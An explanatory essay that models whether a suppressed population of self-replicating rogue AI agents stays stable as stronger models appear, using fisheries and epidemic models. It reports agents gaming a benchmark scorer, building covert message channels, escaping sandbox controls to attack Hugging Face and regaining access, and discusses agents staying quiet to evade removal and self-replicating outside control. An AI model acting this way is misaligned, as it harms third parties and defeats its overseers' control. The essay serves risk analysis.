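# Whether a suppressed rogue AI population stays stable as available models improve

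## What it means to tolerate a rogue AI population

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run without any person's authorisation or control and can add to their own number. An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or renting a server, to reach a goal. Specialists in AI safety and computer security disagree about whether such a population could sustain itself outside a laboratory, and as of early October 2026 no known public report confirms that one has. If one does arise, defenders may be able to keep it small without ever eliminating it. Tolerating the remaining agents might then seem reasonable, much as email providers tolerate some spam. Whether it stays reasonable depends on what happens to those agents as they gain access to better models, cheaper computing and more money. The evidence on this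 comes mostly from laboratory tests, mathematical models and comparisons with ransomware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers under remote command) and endemic disease.

In a hypothetical case, somebody downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards, gives it a little cryptocurrency and instructs it to earn money and spread. The agent rents a server under a false name, installs a copy of itself there, and breaks into a poorly protected company machine to install another. A year later, about 10,000 copies are running in dozens of countries. Cloud companies and police forces shut down about 3,000 of them a month, but the remaining copies create another 3,000, so the total barely changes. The agents commit small frauds, and finding every copy would cost more than the frauds do. Then a developer releases a much stronger model that anyone, including the agents, can download for free.

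Each of those agents is a unit, meaning one active agent with the model, tools, memory and computing power it needs to help add others. The definition follows *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such populations by Crawley and Tanaka, two researchers at Harvard University and NTT Research. They count active AI systems, not machines or running processes. An agent that copies its files to a new server has not added a unit until a second working system there can help add more. A controlling agent with a dozen internal helpers counts as one unit if they act as a single system.

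The newly published model in the example is open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, or weights. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* explains that people with enough technical knowledge can strip the safety guardrails from such a model. The developer cannot recall the copies. An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on, as distinct from its instructions, memory and tools. An agent might in principle replace its base model and keep everything else.

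Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, is an agent's main operating cost because every decision requires it. It also needs hardware that most household devices lack. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) describes a laboratory worm (a self-spreading program) that used an AI model to plan its attacks. The worm could attack printers, cameras and laptops, but to operate it had to find a more powerful machine on the network.

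Suppression is the continuing removal of units, such as the 3,000 shutdowns a month in the example, that holds a population down without eliminating it. A population that survives under suppression is called endemic, meaning persistently present, regardless of how much harm it does.

### Escape, self-sustaining growth and suppression

Press reports use "rogue AI" for very different conditions. In a brief escape, agents evade their limits until the developer that launched them switches them off. A developer can't switch off a self-sustaining population this way, because its agents obtain their own computing power and money and replace their losses. A suppressed population is a self-sustaining one that outsiders keep from growing by steadily removing its agents.

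In July 2026, AI agents briefly escaped during a test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Tens of thousands of agents ran in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200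 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues to how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents broke through the network controls, found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, the processes that handle users' datasets. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the alert to the intrusion and stopped the evaluations. By 23 July they reported having shut down every workload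 that used the research model's family, and on 29 July they found and closed one remaining checkpoint, a saved version of the model.

The agents depended on OpenAI throughout. OpenAI launched them in batches and supplied the computing power, and the attack wound down when many of the runs ended on 12 July. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents installed a small script that fetched new commands every five seconds. This let them control the machines remotely, but it was not another agent. However, Crawley and Tanaka count the recruitment of an already running agent as an addition, and they give this incident as an example. By that count, the group on the message board grew from one member to about 1,200. But every recruit came from a pool that OpenAI kept filling, and Crawley and Tanaka note that successful additions make a population self-sustaining only if they outpace its losses.

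Some specialists object to calling the episode rogue AI. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, in a September 2026 article in Gulf News, blamed negligence, and Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the agents did what their training had rewarded, inside sandboxes with extremely lax security. Their objection is about cause and blame, and it is compatible with the chronology, in which OpenAI briefly tolerated the agents' activity. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network scanning to an earlier ExploitGym run and to agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the following day new agents had built a new message board. No agents in this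 episode reproduced themselves without OpenAI's help, but on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

To become self-sustaining, agents would have to operate without their developer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists among the necessary abilities obtaining the model's weights, getting a working copy onto new computers, and acquiring the money or computing power to keep it running. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from new technologies, told Gulf News that once an agent arranges to run on an outside provider's hardware, its developer can no longer unplug it. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in laboratories, where agents copied a model onto deliberately vulnerable machines after being instructed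 to do so. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the security expert O'Reilly said in May 2026 that he knew of nobody who had done it outside a laboratory with locally run language models.

### The two views as arguments

Suppose that such a population does exist and that defenders are holding it down. On the escalation view, toleration leads by degrees to a threat that nobody can contain any longer. The argument needs six premises:

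1. The population persists. Suppression keeps it small without ending it.
2. Available capability rises. Developers release stronger open-weight models, or stronger closed models leak.
3. The population takes up the gain. Existing units move to the stronger models, or new units built on those models displace them.
4. Suppression does not rise as fast. Defenders get better at finding and removing units more slowly than units get better at surviving and multiplying.
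5. The gain does not reverse. No later measure takes the stronger models away from the population.
6. A danger threshold lies within reach. At some attainable level of capability the population can do catastrophic damage, or can outgrow any removal effort that defenders could mount.

The argument does not require the number of units to rise, because capability per unit, meaning what a single unit can accomplish, can rise instead. If ten thousand agents that used to commit petty fraud can now break into water utilities, a defender who watches only the count will see no change. The fifth premise makes the process a ratchet, meaning a rise that does not reverse when its cause goes away. Without that premise, defenders could fall behind after each release and catch up before the next.

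On the stability view, the population remains a bounded nuisance. Three premises support it:

1. Removal keeps pace. Each improvement in the units meets a matching improvement in detection and shutdown.
2. Resources stay scarce. Suitable hardware and the money to rent it limit how many units can run, and how large a model each can use.
3. Defenders hold better models. The strongest systems stay with developers, governments and security firms, which use them to find weaknesses and hunt units.

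If removal keeps pace with every improvement, the escalation argument fails at its fourth premise, whatever else is true. Scarcity is a weaker objection because it limits only the number of units, and units on the same hardware still become more capable if developers learn to make small models better. Better defensive models are mainly a reason to expect removal to keep pace, but they protect only those who act on what the models find. Gulf News notes that a company of Google's size could strengthen its defences, while smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software.

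### Who has come near to each view

Few people have argued this exact question. The best-known recent warning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower progress at the frontier. In passages quoted by Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with damage possibly in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He adds that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, in Tom's Guide, includes his reasoning that the same misalignment with greater capability could have been catastrophic. This comes close to the premises about rising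 capability and a reachable danger threshold. But Amodei describes a swarm that breaks out and wins, and he makes no claim about one that defenders have suppressed for years.

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), Alvin Ånestrand, who writes on AI forecasting, describes a fictional future that branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier and widely read scenario. The first rogue agents appear in mid-2026, after the release of a sufficiently capable open model. Some escape careless users, and people deliberately launch others with starting funds. By November 2026 there are about 100,000, of which about 70% pursue income, 20% cyberwarfare, 7% miscellaneous aims and 3% destruction. Governments could remove them all only by shutting down most data centres, which the economy could not bear. Instead, they target the most harmful agents first and start building systems to monitor computing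 power. These measures slow the spread but do not stop it.

In early 2027 China steals Agent-2, the leading American model, and both countries use it for autonomous cyberwarfare. Some copies rent commercial computing power, and staff at one provider extract the weights and sell access on the dark web. Within a month anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2. It replaces most of the existing rogue population, and the total grows to about a million. Governments impose strict identity checks on buyers of computing power, but most of the obstacles were built when models were weaker, and Agent-2 gets past them.

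In Ånestrand's story, the rogue population persists, available models suddenly improve, the population comes to run on them, and suppression falls behind. The story is weak evidence, because a scenario can show that its author finds a sequence coherent but not that the sequence is likely. Its dates already look too early, since the middle of 2026 has passed without a confirmed population of any size. The word "replaces" could also mean either that old agents adopt the new model or that new agents crowd them out, and the difference greatly affects whether wealth, contacts and goals carry over.

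Crawley and Tanaka also offer some theoretical support. In their model, agents that collaborate can have a critical population size, above which the population grows rapidly. They warn that capability gains may lower this size, so researchers would need to estimate it again for each generation of AI models. However, they present this as a toy model and do not use it to predict real populations.

Some security specialists, however, doubt that self-sustaining AI swarms are realistic. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects several of their replies to Amodei. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such stories skip the steps from concept to reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that the variety of networks and technologies on the internet makes taking over all of it nearly impossible, and expensive.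 The argument most relevant to stability came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who pointed out that a traditional botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off; if it uses an open one, somebody still has to pay for the hardware. Lee called this a leash that defenders never had on a botnet. Agents that hijack machines instead of renting them are less constrained, though they still have to find machines powerful enough.

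Other practitioners Sabin interviewed put the danger threshold much lower than control of the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel said persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers.

These sceptics doubt that a rogue population would form, largely because of the limits of present hardware. None has claimed that a suppressed population would stay harmless as models improve. Jeff Watkins, a consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because of the resources it needs. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that today's smartest models require massive data centres and that few places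 in the world could host them. These limits support the stability view only if they also apply to future dangerous models, and they would not apply to one small enough to run on an ordinary rented server.

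## Why an endemic threat need not be stable or mild

The stability view predicts that a suppressed population will remain a bounded nuisance, but "stable" can mean four things. The number of units, the capability of each unit, or the total harm the population does each month can hold steady. Ecologists also call a population stable if it returns to its old level after a disturbance, whatever that level is.

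Suppose each of the 10,000 agents in the earlier example can at first finish jobs that would take a skilled person an hour, such as writing a fraudulent email and handling the replies. The agents then switch to a stronger open-weight model, and each can finish jobs that would take a skilled person a full day, such as breaking into a company's network and reaching its payment system. Removals and additions still balance, so the count stays at 10,000.

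Capability per unit, however, has risen more than eightfold with the move from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, because many day-long jobs can't be split into separate hour-long ones. What an intruder does in the afternoon depends on what it found in the morning, so an agent that loses track after an hour completes none of the intrusion rather than an eighth of it.

An upgrade to better models may or may not increase total harm. Suppose 10,000 units each took $100 a month through petty fraud, for a total of $1 million. If 100 of them now each carry out one intrusion a month that costs the victim $50,000, they add $5 million. But if all 10,000 use their new ability only to hide better, or if companies have already fixed the weaknesses that a day-long job would exploit, the harm may stay the same. Monthly losses can also stay flat while the risk of a rare disaster rises. Suppose the upgrade creates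 a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an attack costing $10 billion. That adds $10 million a month to the expected harm, yet there is a 94% chance that five years would pass without such an attack.

A steady count does not show whether the population would return to its old level after a shock. Suppose the count has held at 10,000 and police seize enough servers to halve it. If a shortage of suitable hardware had been limiting the agents, the survivors would now have room to multiply, and the count would climb back towards 10,000. Ecologists would call that population stable, and the raid would have reduced it only temporarily. But if each unit adds 0.3 units a month and defenders remove 30% of the population a month, additions and removals balance at any size. The population would then stay at 5,000 after the raid, or at 13,000 after a lapse in enforcement.

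Calling a rogue AI population a bounded nuisance implies a limit on the harm it can do, including rare and very large harm. A steady number of rogue AIs supports that claim only if something also limits the harm each one can do.

### What "endemic" means for a disease

Epidemiologists call a disease "endemic" when it persists in a population without surging out of control. Gavi's *How can the world adapt to COVID-19 in the long term?* explains that cases continue long term, with occasional peaks and troughs, and that endemic diseases range from the common cold to malaria.

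During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people took "endemic" to mean that the danger had passed. Aris Katzourakis, who studies virus evolution at the University of Oxford, objected in a 2022 comment in *Nature*. In a passage quoted by CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, he complained that policymakers were using the word as "an excuse to do little or nothing". Michaelis and Wass, in *It does not matter whether COVID-19 is pandemic or endemic*, add that endemic diseases often kill more people than epidemics or pandemics do, and can require the same restrictions.

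Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95% of them lived in the WHO African Region, where most of the victims were children under five. Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, according to Shetty's *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (2026).

Neither malaria nor tuberculosis has stayed at a constant level. There were roughly 9 million more malaria cases in 2024 than in 2023, even though 47 countries have eliminated the disease. Tuberculosis killed 1.74 million people in 2015. By 2025, deaths had fallen by 35%, but the rate of new cases had fallen by only 14%, so tracking cases alone would have missed most of the improvement. With rogue agents, the harm could instead grow faster than the number of agents.

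The toll also depends on continued control efforts. WHO estimates that newer tools, including vaccines and improved bed nets, prevented about a million malaria deaths in 2024. Without them, the toll would have been about 1.6 million. WHO also warns that funding cuts and growing drug resistance threaten these gains.

### Why parasites were expected to become mild

One biological argument predicts that a persistent threat will become harmless. A parasite that kills its host destroys its own habitat, so over time the mildest strains should survive best. Textbooks have illustrated this with the myxoma virus in its original host, the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit. In the tapeti, the virus causes little more than a skin growth, from which mosquitoes carry it to the next animal.

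Roy Anderson and Robert May, who applied mathematics to the spread of disease, replaced this argument with a trade-off theory in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* (1982). In a simple version, the number of new infections that one infected host causes, when every other host is susceptible, is

R₀ = β / (μ + α + γ)

Here β is the number of new infections an infected host causes per day. An infection ends when the host dies of something else (at rate μ), dies of the infection (α) or recovers (γ). The average infection therefore lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) days, and R₀ is β multiplied by that length. If catching one strain protects a host against the others, the strain with the highest R₀ tends to displace the rest.

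If β and γ are the same for every strain, a deadlier strain differs only in having a larger α. Its infections end sooner and its R₀ is lower, so the mildest strain outcompetes the others. May and Anderson pointed out in 1983 that the old prediction depends on transmission and recovery being independent of virulence (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). In many diseases, however, the growth that damages the host also helps the parasite spread or delays recovery. The level of harm that gives the parasite its highest R₀ can then be low, intermediate or high.

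The following table compares three invented strains, ignoring deaths from other causes. The last two columns show what happens if hosts become resistant and their daily recovery rate rises by 0.15.

| Strain | β | α | γ | R₀ | Hosts killed | R₀ in resistant hosts | Resistant hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0% | 0.8 | 0% |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 6 | 40% | 1.5 | 10% |
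| Severe | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 1.6 | 40% |

In ordinary hosts, the moderate strain does best. The severe strain infects more new hosts per day but kills its hosts in half the time, while hosts clear the mild strain too soon. Once hosts become resistant, the severe strain narrowly overtakes the moderate one, and the mild strain dies out because each case causes fewer than one new case. The death rate among infected hosts stays at 40%, even though a more dangerous strain has taken over.

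### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

In 1950, researchers released myxoma virus at five sites in south-eastern Australia to control European rabbits. The virus seemed to die out, then spread across much of the south-east that summer. The released strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, and some local populations fell by 99% to 100%.

Researchers tested later samples of the virus on laboratory rabbits whose ancestors had never been exposed to it, so the basis for comparison stayed the same while the wild rabbits changed. They graded the samples from 1, which kills about 99.5% of these rabbits, usually within 13 days, to 5, which kills fewer than half. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly weaker strains came to dominate within two years. These still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, so mosquitoes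 had more time to pick up the virus. Grade 3 strains, which kill 70% to 95%, were then the most common for about 30 years.

Experiments showed why the most and least virulent strains did badly. Grade 1 virus killed rabbits early, and rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled grade 5 virus. Mosquitoes spread grade 4 virus best from laboratory rabbits, yet grade 3 was the most common in the wild. Kerr and colleagues think this was most likely because wild rabbits were becoming resistant. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers infected rabbits from successive generations with the same grade 3 strain. Over seven years, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. Resistant wild rabbits could survive a virus that would kill most laboratory rabbits, so a somewhat more virulent strain spread better.

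The clearest evidence of a later rise in virulence comes from Britain, where myxoma virus arrived in 1953. In 1966, wild rabbits survived a grade 3 strain only slightly better than laboratory rabbits did, but by 1976 nearly 80% of rabbits from the same place survived it. By 1981, grade 2 strains, which kill 95% to 99% of laboratory rabbits, made up nearly 36% of British samples, while the milder grade 4 strains had fallen below 2%. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* describes rising resistance as a likely cause of selection for greater virulence.

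Later Australian evidence is more limited. Of six viruses from the 1990s with known grades, three were grade 1 and three were grade 4 or 5, which is too few to establish a trend. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that all the viruses it tested from 2012 to 2015 could kill laboratory rabbits rapidly, but that they behaved like milder grades in a line of rabbits with some natural resistance. The harm a strain does therefore depends on the host as well as the virus, so harm in the wild can stay level while the virus becomes more dangerous to laboratory rabbits.

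Rabbits did not recover their old numbers either. Kerr and colleagues cite one estimate that, by the early 1990s, rabbit numbers were at perhaps 5% of their former level in farming areas and 25% in the drier rangelands.

### What carries over to rogue agents

Myxoma virus damages the animal it needs for transmission. Similarly, a rogue agent on a hijacked computer would end its own run by wrecking the computer. But an agent on a rented server can empty a stranger's bank account without damaging the server, so the harm it does shortens its run mainly by prompting someone to find it and shut it down.

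There is still reason to expect some mildness, because destructive agents attract investigators. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments go after the most harmful ones first. If a destructive agent adds one unit a month but lasts only a month, it leaves one successor on average. A quiet agent that adds 0.3 units a month and lasts six months leaves 1.8. After several generations, most of the population would be quiet agents, even if none of them had planned to hold back.

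The history of myxoma virus in rabbits strengthens this case, because weaker strains took over while people were still releasing highly virulent ones. When researchers later released the very virulent Lausanne strain in experiments, the strains already in the field outcompeted it. By analogy, a powerful new model would not automatically fill the rogue population with destructive agents.

However, the virulent strains lost because killing their hosts quickly gave them less time to spread. A stronger base model may need more expensive hardware, but greater ability doesn't force an agent to attract attention. The agent can use that ability to hide, earn money and make copies of itself. Selection for quiet behaviour would then restrain agents' actions without reducing their capabilities, and it might favour the more capable agents.

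Harm can also help agents spread. If an agent steals money to rent servers, a larger theft may pay for more copies. In trade-off theory, this would mean that β rises with harm, and the most successful agents may be moderately or very harmful. The result depends on how much of the stolen money agents can spend before defenders catch them, which nobody has measured.

The harm a threat causes may even change as a side effect of adaptations that help it survive. Markov, Katzourakis and Stilianakis (2022) argued in *Antigenic evolution will lead to new SARS-CoV-2 variants with unpredictable severity* that the relative mildness of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was a coincidence, and that later variants able to escape immunity might be more severe. Similarly, rogue agents might adopt a stronger model because it helps them survive, and also gain the ability to attack a power company.

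Even where selection favours mildness, it works only after the harmful versions have done damage. The first myxoma outbreak killed tens of millions of rabbits, by a contemporary estimate, before weaker strains took over. If one generation of rogue agents could do catastrophic damage, quieter agents would replace it too late to prevent that damage.

Unlike a virus, an agent may also be able to change its behaviour within its lifetime. One that stays quiet while weak could act differently after an upgrade. A fall in visible damage would therefore be weak evidence that a rogue population had become safe, unless defenders could show that its capability per unit had not risen.

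## Constant suppression against a rising growth rate

Fisheries scientists have a simple equation for a population that grows by itself while people steadily remove part of it. Schaefer (1954), in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*, worked it out for commercial fishing and applied it to the Pacific halibut and the California sardine. A fleet that fishes equally hard every year catches about the same share of the stock, and the equation gives the level at which the stock settles. If we replace fish with rogue agents and catches with shutdowns, it gives the level at which the rogue population settles under constant suppression.

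### The fixed-effort model

Let N be the number of units. While computing power and money are plentiful, each unit adds r new ones a month, so r is the growth rate of a small, unsuppressed population. As the agents use up the suitable hardware and the easy sources of income, adding units gets harder. The carrying capacity, K, is the largest population those resources can sustain. The simplest assumption is that growth per unit falls in a straight line, from r near N = 0 to zero at N = K. At size N, each unit then adds r(1 − N/K) a month.

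Defenders meanwhile remove a fixed share of the units, s, each month. The rate at which the population changes, written dN/dt, is additions minus removals:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − sN

The population stops changing when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by N gives r(1 − N/K) = s, and rearranging gives the resting level, N*:

N* = K(1 − s/r)

Suppose K is 100,000, r is 0.50 and s is 0.45. The resting level is 100,000 × (1 − 0.9), or 10,000 units. At that size the agents are using a tenth of the available resources, so each unit adds 0.45 units a month instead of 0.50. About 4,500 new units appear each month, and defenders shut down the same number.

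The count returns to 10,000 after a small rise or fall, because additions outnumber removals below that level and removals outnumber additions above it. The population is therefore stable in the ecologists' sense, but only weakly. A small disturbance fades at the rate r − s, here 5% a month, so half of it would remain after 14 months. If defenders raise s above 0.50, the population dies out, because the units can't replace their losses even with plenty of room.

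Crawley and Tanaka's equation for agents that work independently suggests that r is the chance that an attempt to add units succeeds, multiplied by the average number of units a success adds and divided by the time an attempt takes. If every unit makes one attempt a month, 10% of attempts succeed and each success adds five units, r is 0.50. A better model that raised the success rate to 12% would raise r to 0.60. Crawley and Tanaka leave out scarcity, so their population of independent agents grows without limit if the success rate is high enough to outpace losses, and declines if it is not. A suppressed population can settle at a level above zero only if K is finite.

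### How far removal has to rise

Suppose the agents adopt that better model and defenders go on removing units at the same rate. With r at 0.60 and s still at 0.45, the resting level rises to 25,000. At r = 0.90 it is 50,000. To keep the count constant instead, defenders need

s = r(1 − N*/K)

where N* is now the level they want to hold. The following table applies both formulas to the example.

| Growth rate (r) | Carrying capacity (K) | Resting level if s stays at 0.45 | Removal rate needed to hold 10,000 |
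|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 0.57 |

For a fixed K, the removal rate s must rise in proportion to the growth rate r to keep the population stable. If r doubles every year, s must too. Cheaper computing or accumulated wealth could also increase K, and s would then have to rise further. Constant removal effort therefore keeps the population stable only if r and K are also constant, so an argument for stability has to include a reason to expect either that or a matching rise in removal.

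The resting level is most sensitive to changes in r or s when the two are close, as they are when defenders hold a population far below its carrying capacity. At r = 0.50 and s = 0.45, a 1% rise in r raises the resting level by about 9%. At r = 0.90, with s unchanged, it raises the level by only about 1%. This sensitivity would also make the outcome hard to predict. If defenders estimated r at 0.50 but could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the true resting level could be anything from zero to about 18,000. The same sensitivity can also help defenders, since raising removal by 11% from 0.45 would bring the population to the edge of extinction.

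The growth would be gradual. After r rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the count increases by about 900 in the first month. It reaches roughly 15,500 after six months and 20,000 after a year. Defenders who judged a new model's effect by the first few weeks would see less than a tenth of the eventual increase.

Holding s at 0.45 also requires more shutdowns as the population grows, from 4,500 a month at 10,000 units to 11,250 at 25,000. Defenders who acted early enough to hold the count at 10,000 would need only 5,400 a month, although each might take more effort because there would be fewer units to find. The model assumes that defenders can always make the extra shutdowns. If they reach the limit of their capacity, the removal rate falls as the population grows, and the population can suddenly escape control.

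The model supports the stability view in one respect, because the count can't settle above K however high r climbs. Even if r were 4.5, nine times its starting value, the count would settle at 90,000. Scarcity therefore does limit the number of units, as the stability view supposes, but that limit may be many times the population that defenders originally agreed to tolerate.

### The reproduction number

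Epidemiologists use the same equation for an infection that people can catch again after recovering. Let K be the number of people and I the number infected, with β and γ again the rates of infection and recovery, now per month. A share I/K of the people whom an infected person meets already have the infection, so

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/K) − γI

This is Schaefer's equation with β in place of r and γ in place of s. Reinfection is a reasonable assumption for hijacked computers, because an agent can break into a machine again if the owner removes the intruder without fixing the weakness. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models the spread of unsafe behaviour among AI agents' sessions, also allows a session to become affected again after a reset.

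The R₀ of the parasite example is the basic reproduction number, which leaves out immunity and public health measures. *Real-time estimation of the effective reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2* defines the effective reproduction number, Rₜ, as the average number of people one infected person infects at a particular time, given the immunity and public health measures in place. An outbreak grows while Rₜ is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

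A rogue unit under suppression lasts 1/s months on average. While resources are plentiful, it adds r units a month, so over its lifetime it adds r/s. In the example this is 0.50/0.45, or about 1.11, and it rises to 1.33 when r is 0.60 and to 2 when r is 0.90. As the population grows, scarcity lowers this lifetime total until it equals 1 at the resting level. The resting level depends on the ratio r/s, so if agents multiplied twice as fast and defenders also caught them twice as fast, the population would settle at the same level as before.

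### Faster variants under the same restrictions

England's COVID-19 restrictions came close to an experiment on this point, because they applied at the same time to variants that spread at different speeds. Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, used 281,178 viral genomes to track 71 lineages across 315 local authorities between September 2020 and June 2021. A national lockdown from 5 November to 1 December 2020 reduced total cases, but in 246 of the 315 areas the new Alpha variant grew while the other lineages shrank. A review, *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, gives the study's average Rₜ during the lockdown as 1.25 for Alpha and 0.85 for the others.

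A falling total can hide such growth. Suppose an area has 100 cases a day, 5 of them Alpha, and each group multiplies by its Rₜ every 5.1 days, the interval Vöhringer and colleagues used. After five intervals, about the length of the lockdown, daily cases would have fallen to 57, but Alpha cases would have tripled to 15. After five more, the total would have risen to 65, and about 70% of cases would be Alpha. Defenders who counted rogue agents without checking which base model each ran on could miss the same kind of growth.

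Alpha kept growing in most areas under December's regional restrictions, and national cases peaked at 72,088 a day on 29 December. The government then imposed a stricter lockdown that also closed schools to most pupils, and both Alpha and the other lineages shrank in 93% of areas. By 8 March cases had fallen to about 5,500 a day, partly because of immunity from infection and vaccination. Then the Delta variant arrived, growing about 59% faster than Alpha per 5.1 days. By 26 June it made up 98% of the sampled genomes. Vöhringer and colleagues estimate that new variants raised the virus's average growth rate in England by a factor of 2.39 in less than a year.

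Alpha might have grown faster without having a higher reproduction number, for example if each infection passed to the next person sooner. Restrictions would then have controlled it more easily. *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* (Davies, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) tested this and four other explanations against data on deaths, hospital patients and infections. A shorter interval between infections fitted poorly, because it implied that Alpha's share would fall under the strict measures of late December. Greater transmissibility fitted best, and the paper's estimates of the increase ranged from 43% to 90%.

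New Zealand's COVID-19 controls stopped achieving elimination when a faster-spreading variant arrived. According to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*, the country's alert-level system eliminated three community outbreaks between March 2020 and March 2021. When Delta appeared in August 2021, the authorities responded quickly under the same system but could only suppress it. Delta's R₀ was at least 6, compared with 2.5 to 3 for the original strain. Growing immunity can't explain the worse result, because it would have slowed Delta. Chance and the outbreak's size at discovery may have contributed, so this is weaker evidence than the English comparison, where both groups of lineages faced the same conditions.

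These cases support the model's prediction that fixed measures can fail against a faster-growing version, but they show less clearly how much stronger the measures must become. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* estimates that Alpha raised Rₜ by a factor of 1.35. Rₜ had been 0.7 to 0.9 in the first national lockdown, so multiplying by 1.35 would give 0.9 to 1.2 for Alpha under similar rules. But in the regions where Alpha dominated in January 2021, Rₜ was about 0.8. People may have followed the rules more closely, or Alpha's advantage may have been smaller under lockdown than outside it. A stronger AI model could likewise give rogue agents a large advantage against weak defences and a smaller one against strict ones, in which case removal would not have to rise by as much as the advantage against weak defences suggests.

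### Number multiplied by capability

Davies and colleagues found no clear change in the share of Alpha infections that led to death, but cautioned that their data, which ran to 24 December, were too early to settle the question. A variant that infects more people will cause more deaths even if each infection is no more severe. A better base model could increase both the number of rogue agents and what each can do.

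A crude measure of danger is the number of units multiplied by capability per unit, c. If c starts at 1, 10,000 units give a total of 10,000. A new model might then raise the growth rate, r, to 0.60 and c to 1.5. If the removal rate, s, stays at 0.45, the total becomes 25,000 × 1.5, or 37,500. If defenders raise s to 0.54, the count stays at 10,000, but the total still rises by half, to 15,000. To keep the total at 10,000, they must cut the population to about 6,700 units, which requires raising s to 0.56.

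If c rose to 8, they could tolerate only 1,250 units and would need s to be 0.5925. Eliminating the population requires s above 0.60. So as capability per unit grows, the removal rate needed to hold the danger constant approaches the rate needed for elimination. Multiplying the number of units by capability per unit may also understate the problem, since weaker agents can't always divide up a job that one stronger agent can finish.

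### Assumptions that could fail

The model assumes that every unit faces the same risk of removal and the same competition for resources. In practice, some hosting companies act on complaints within hours and others ignore them. Suppose half of the carrying capacity lies with companies where s is 0.80 and half with companies where it is 0.10. The average is still 0.45, but the agents die out in the strict half and settle at 40,000 in the lax half, four times the number in the original example. If agents can move between the halves, some will keep appearing in the strict one. Uneven conditions can also help defenders. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* notes that shared prompts and common model versions can cause failures to cluster. A population that mostly runs one model may share a flaw that makes many units easy to find at once.

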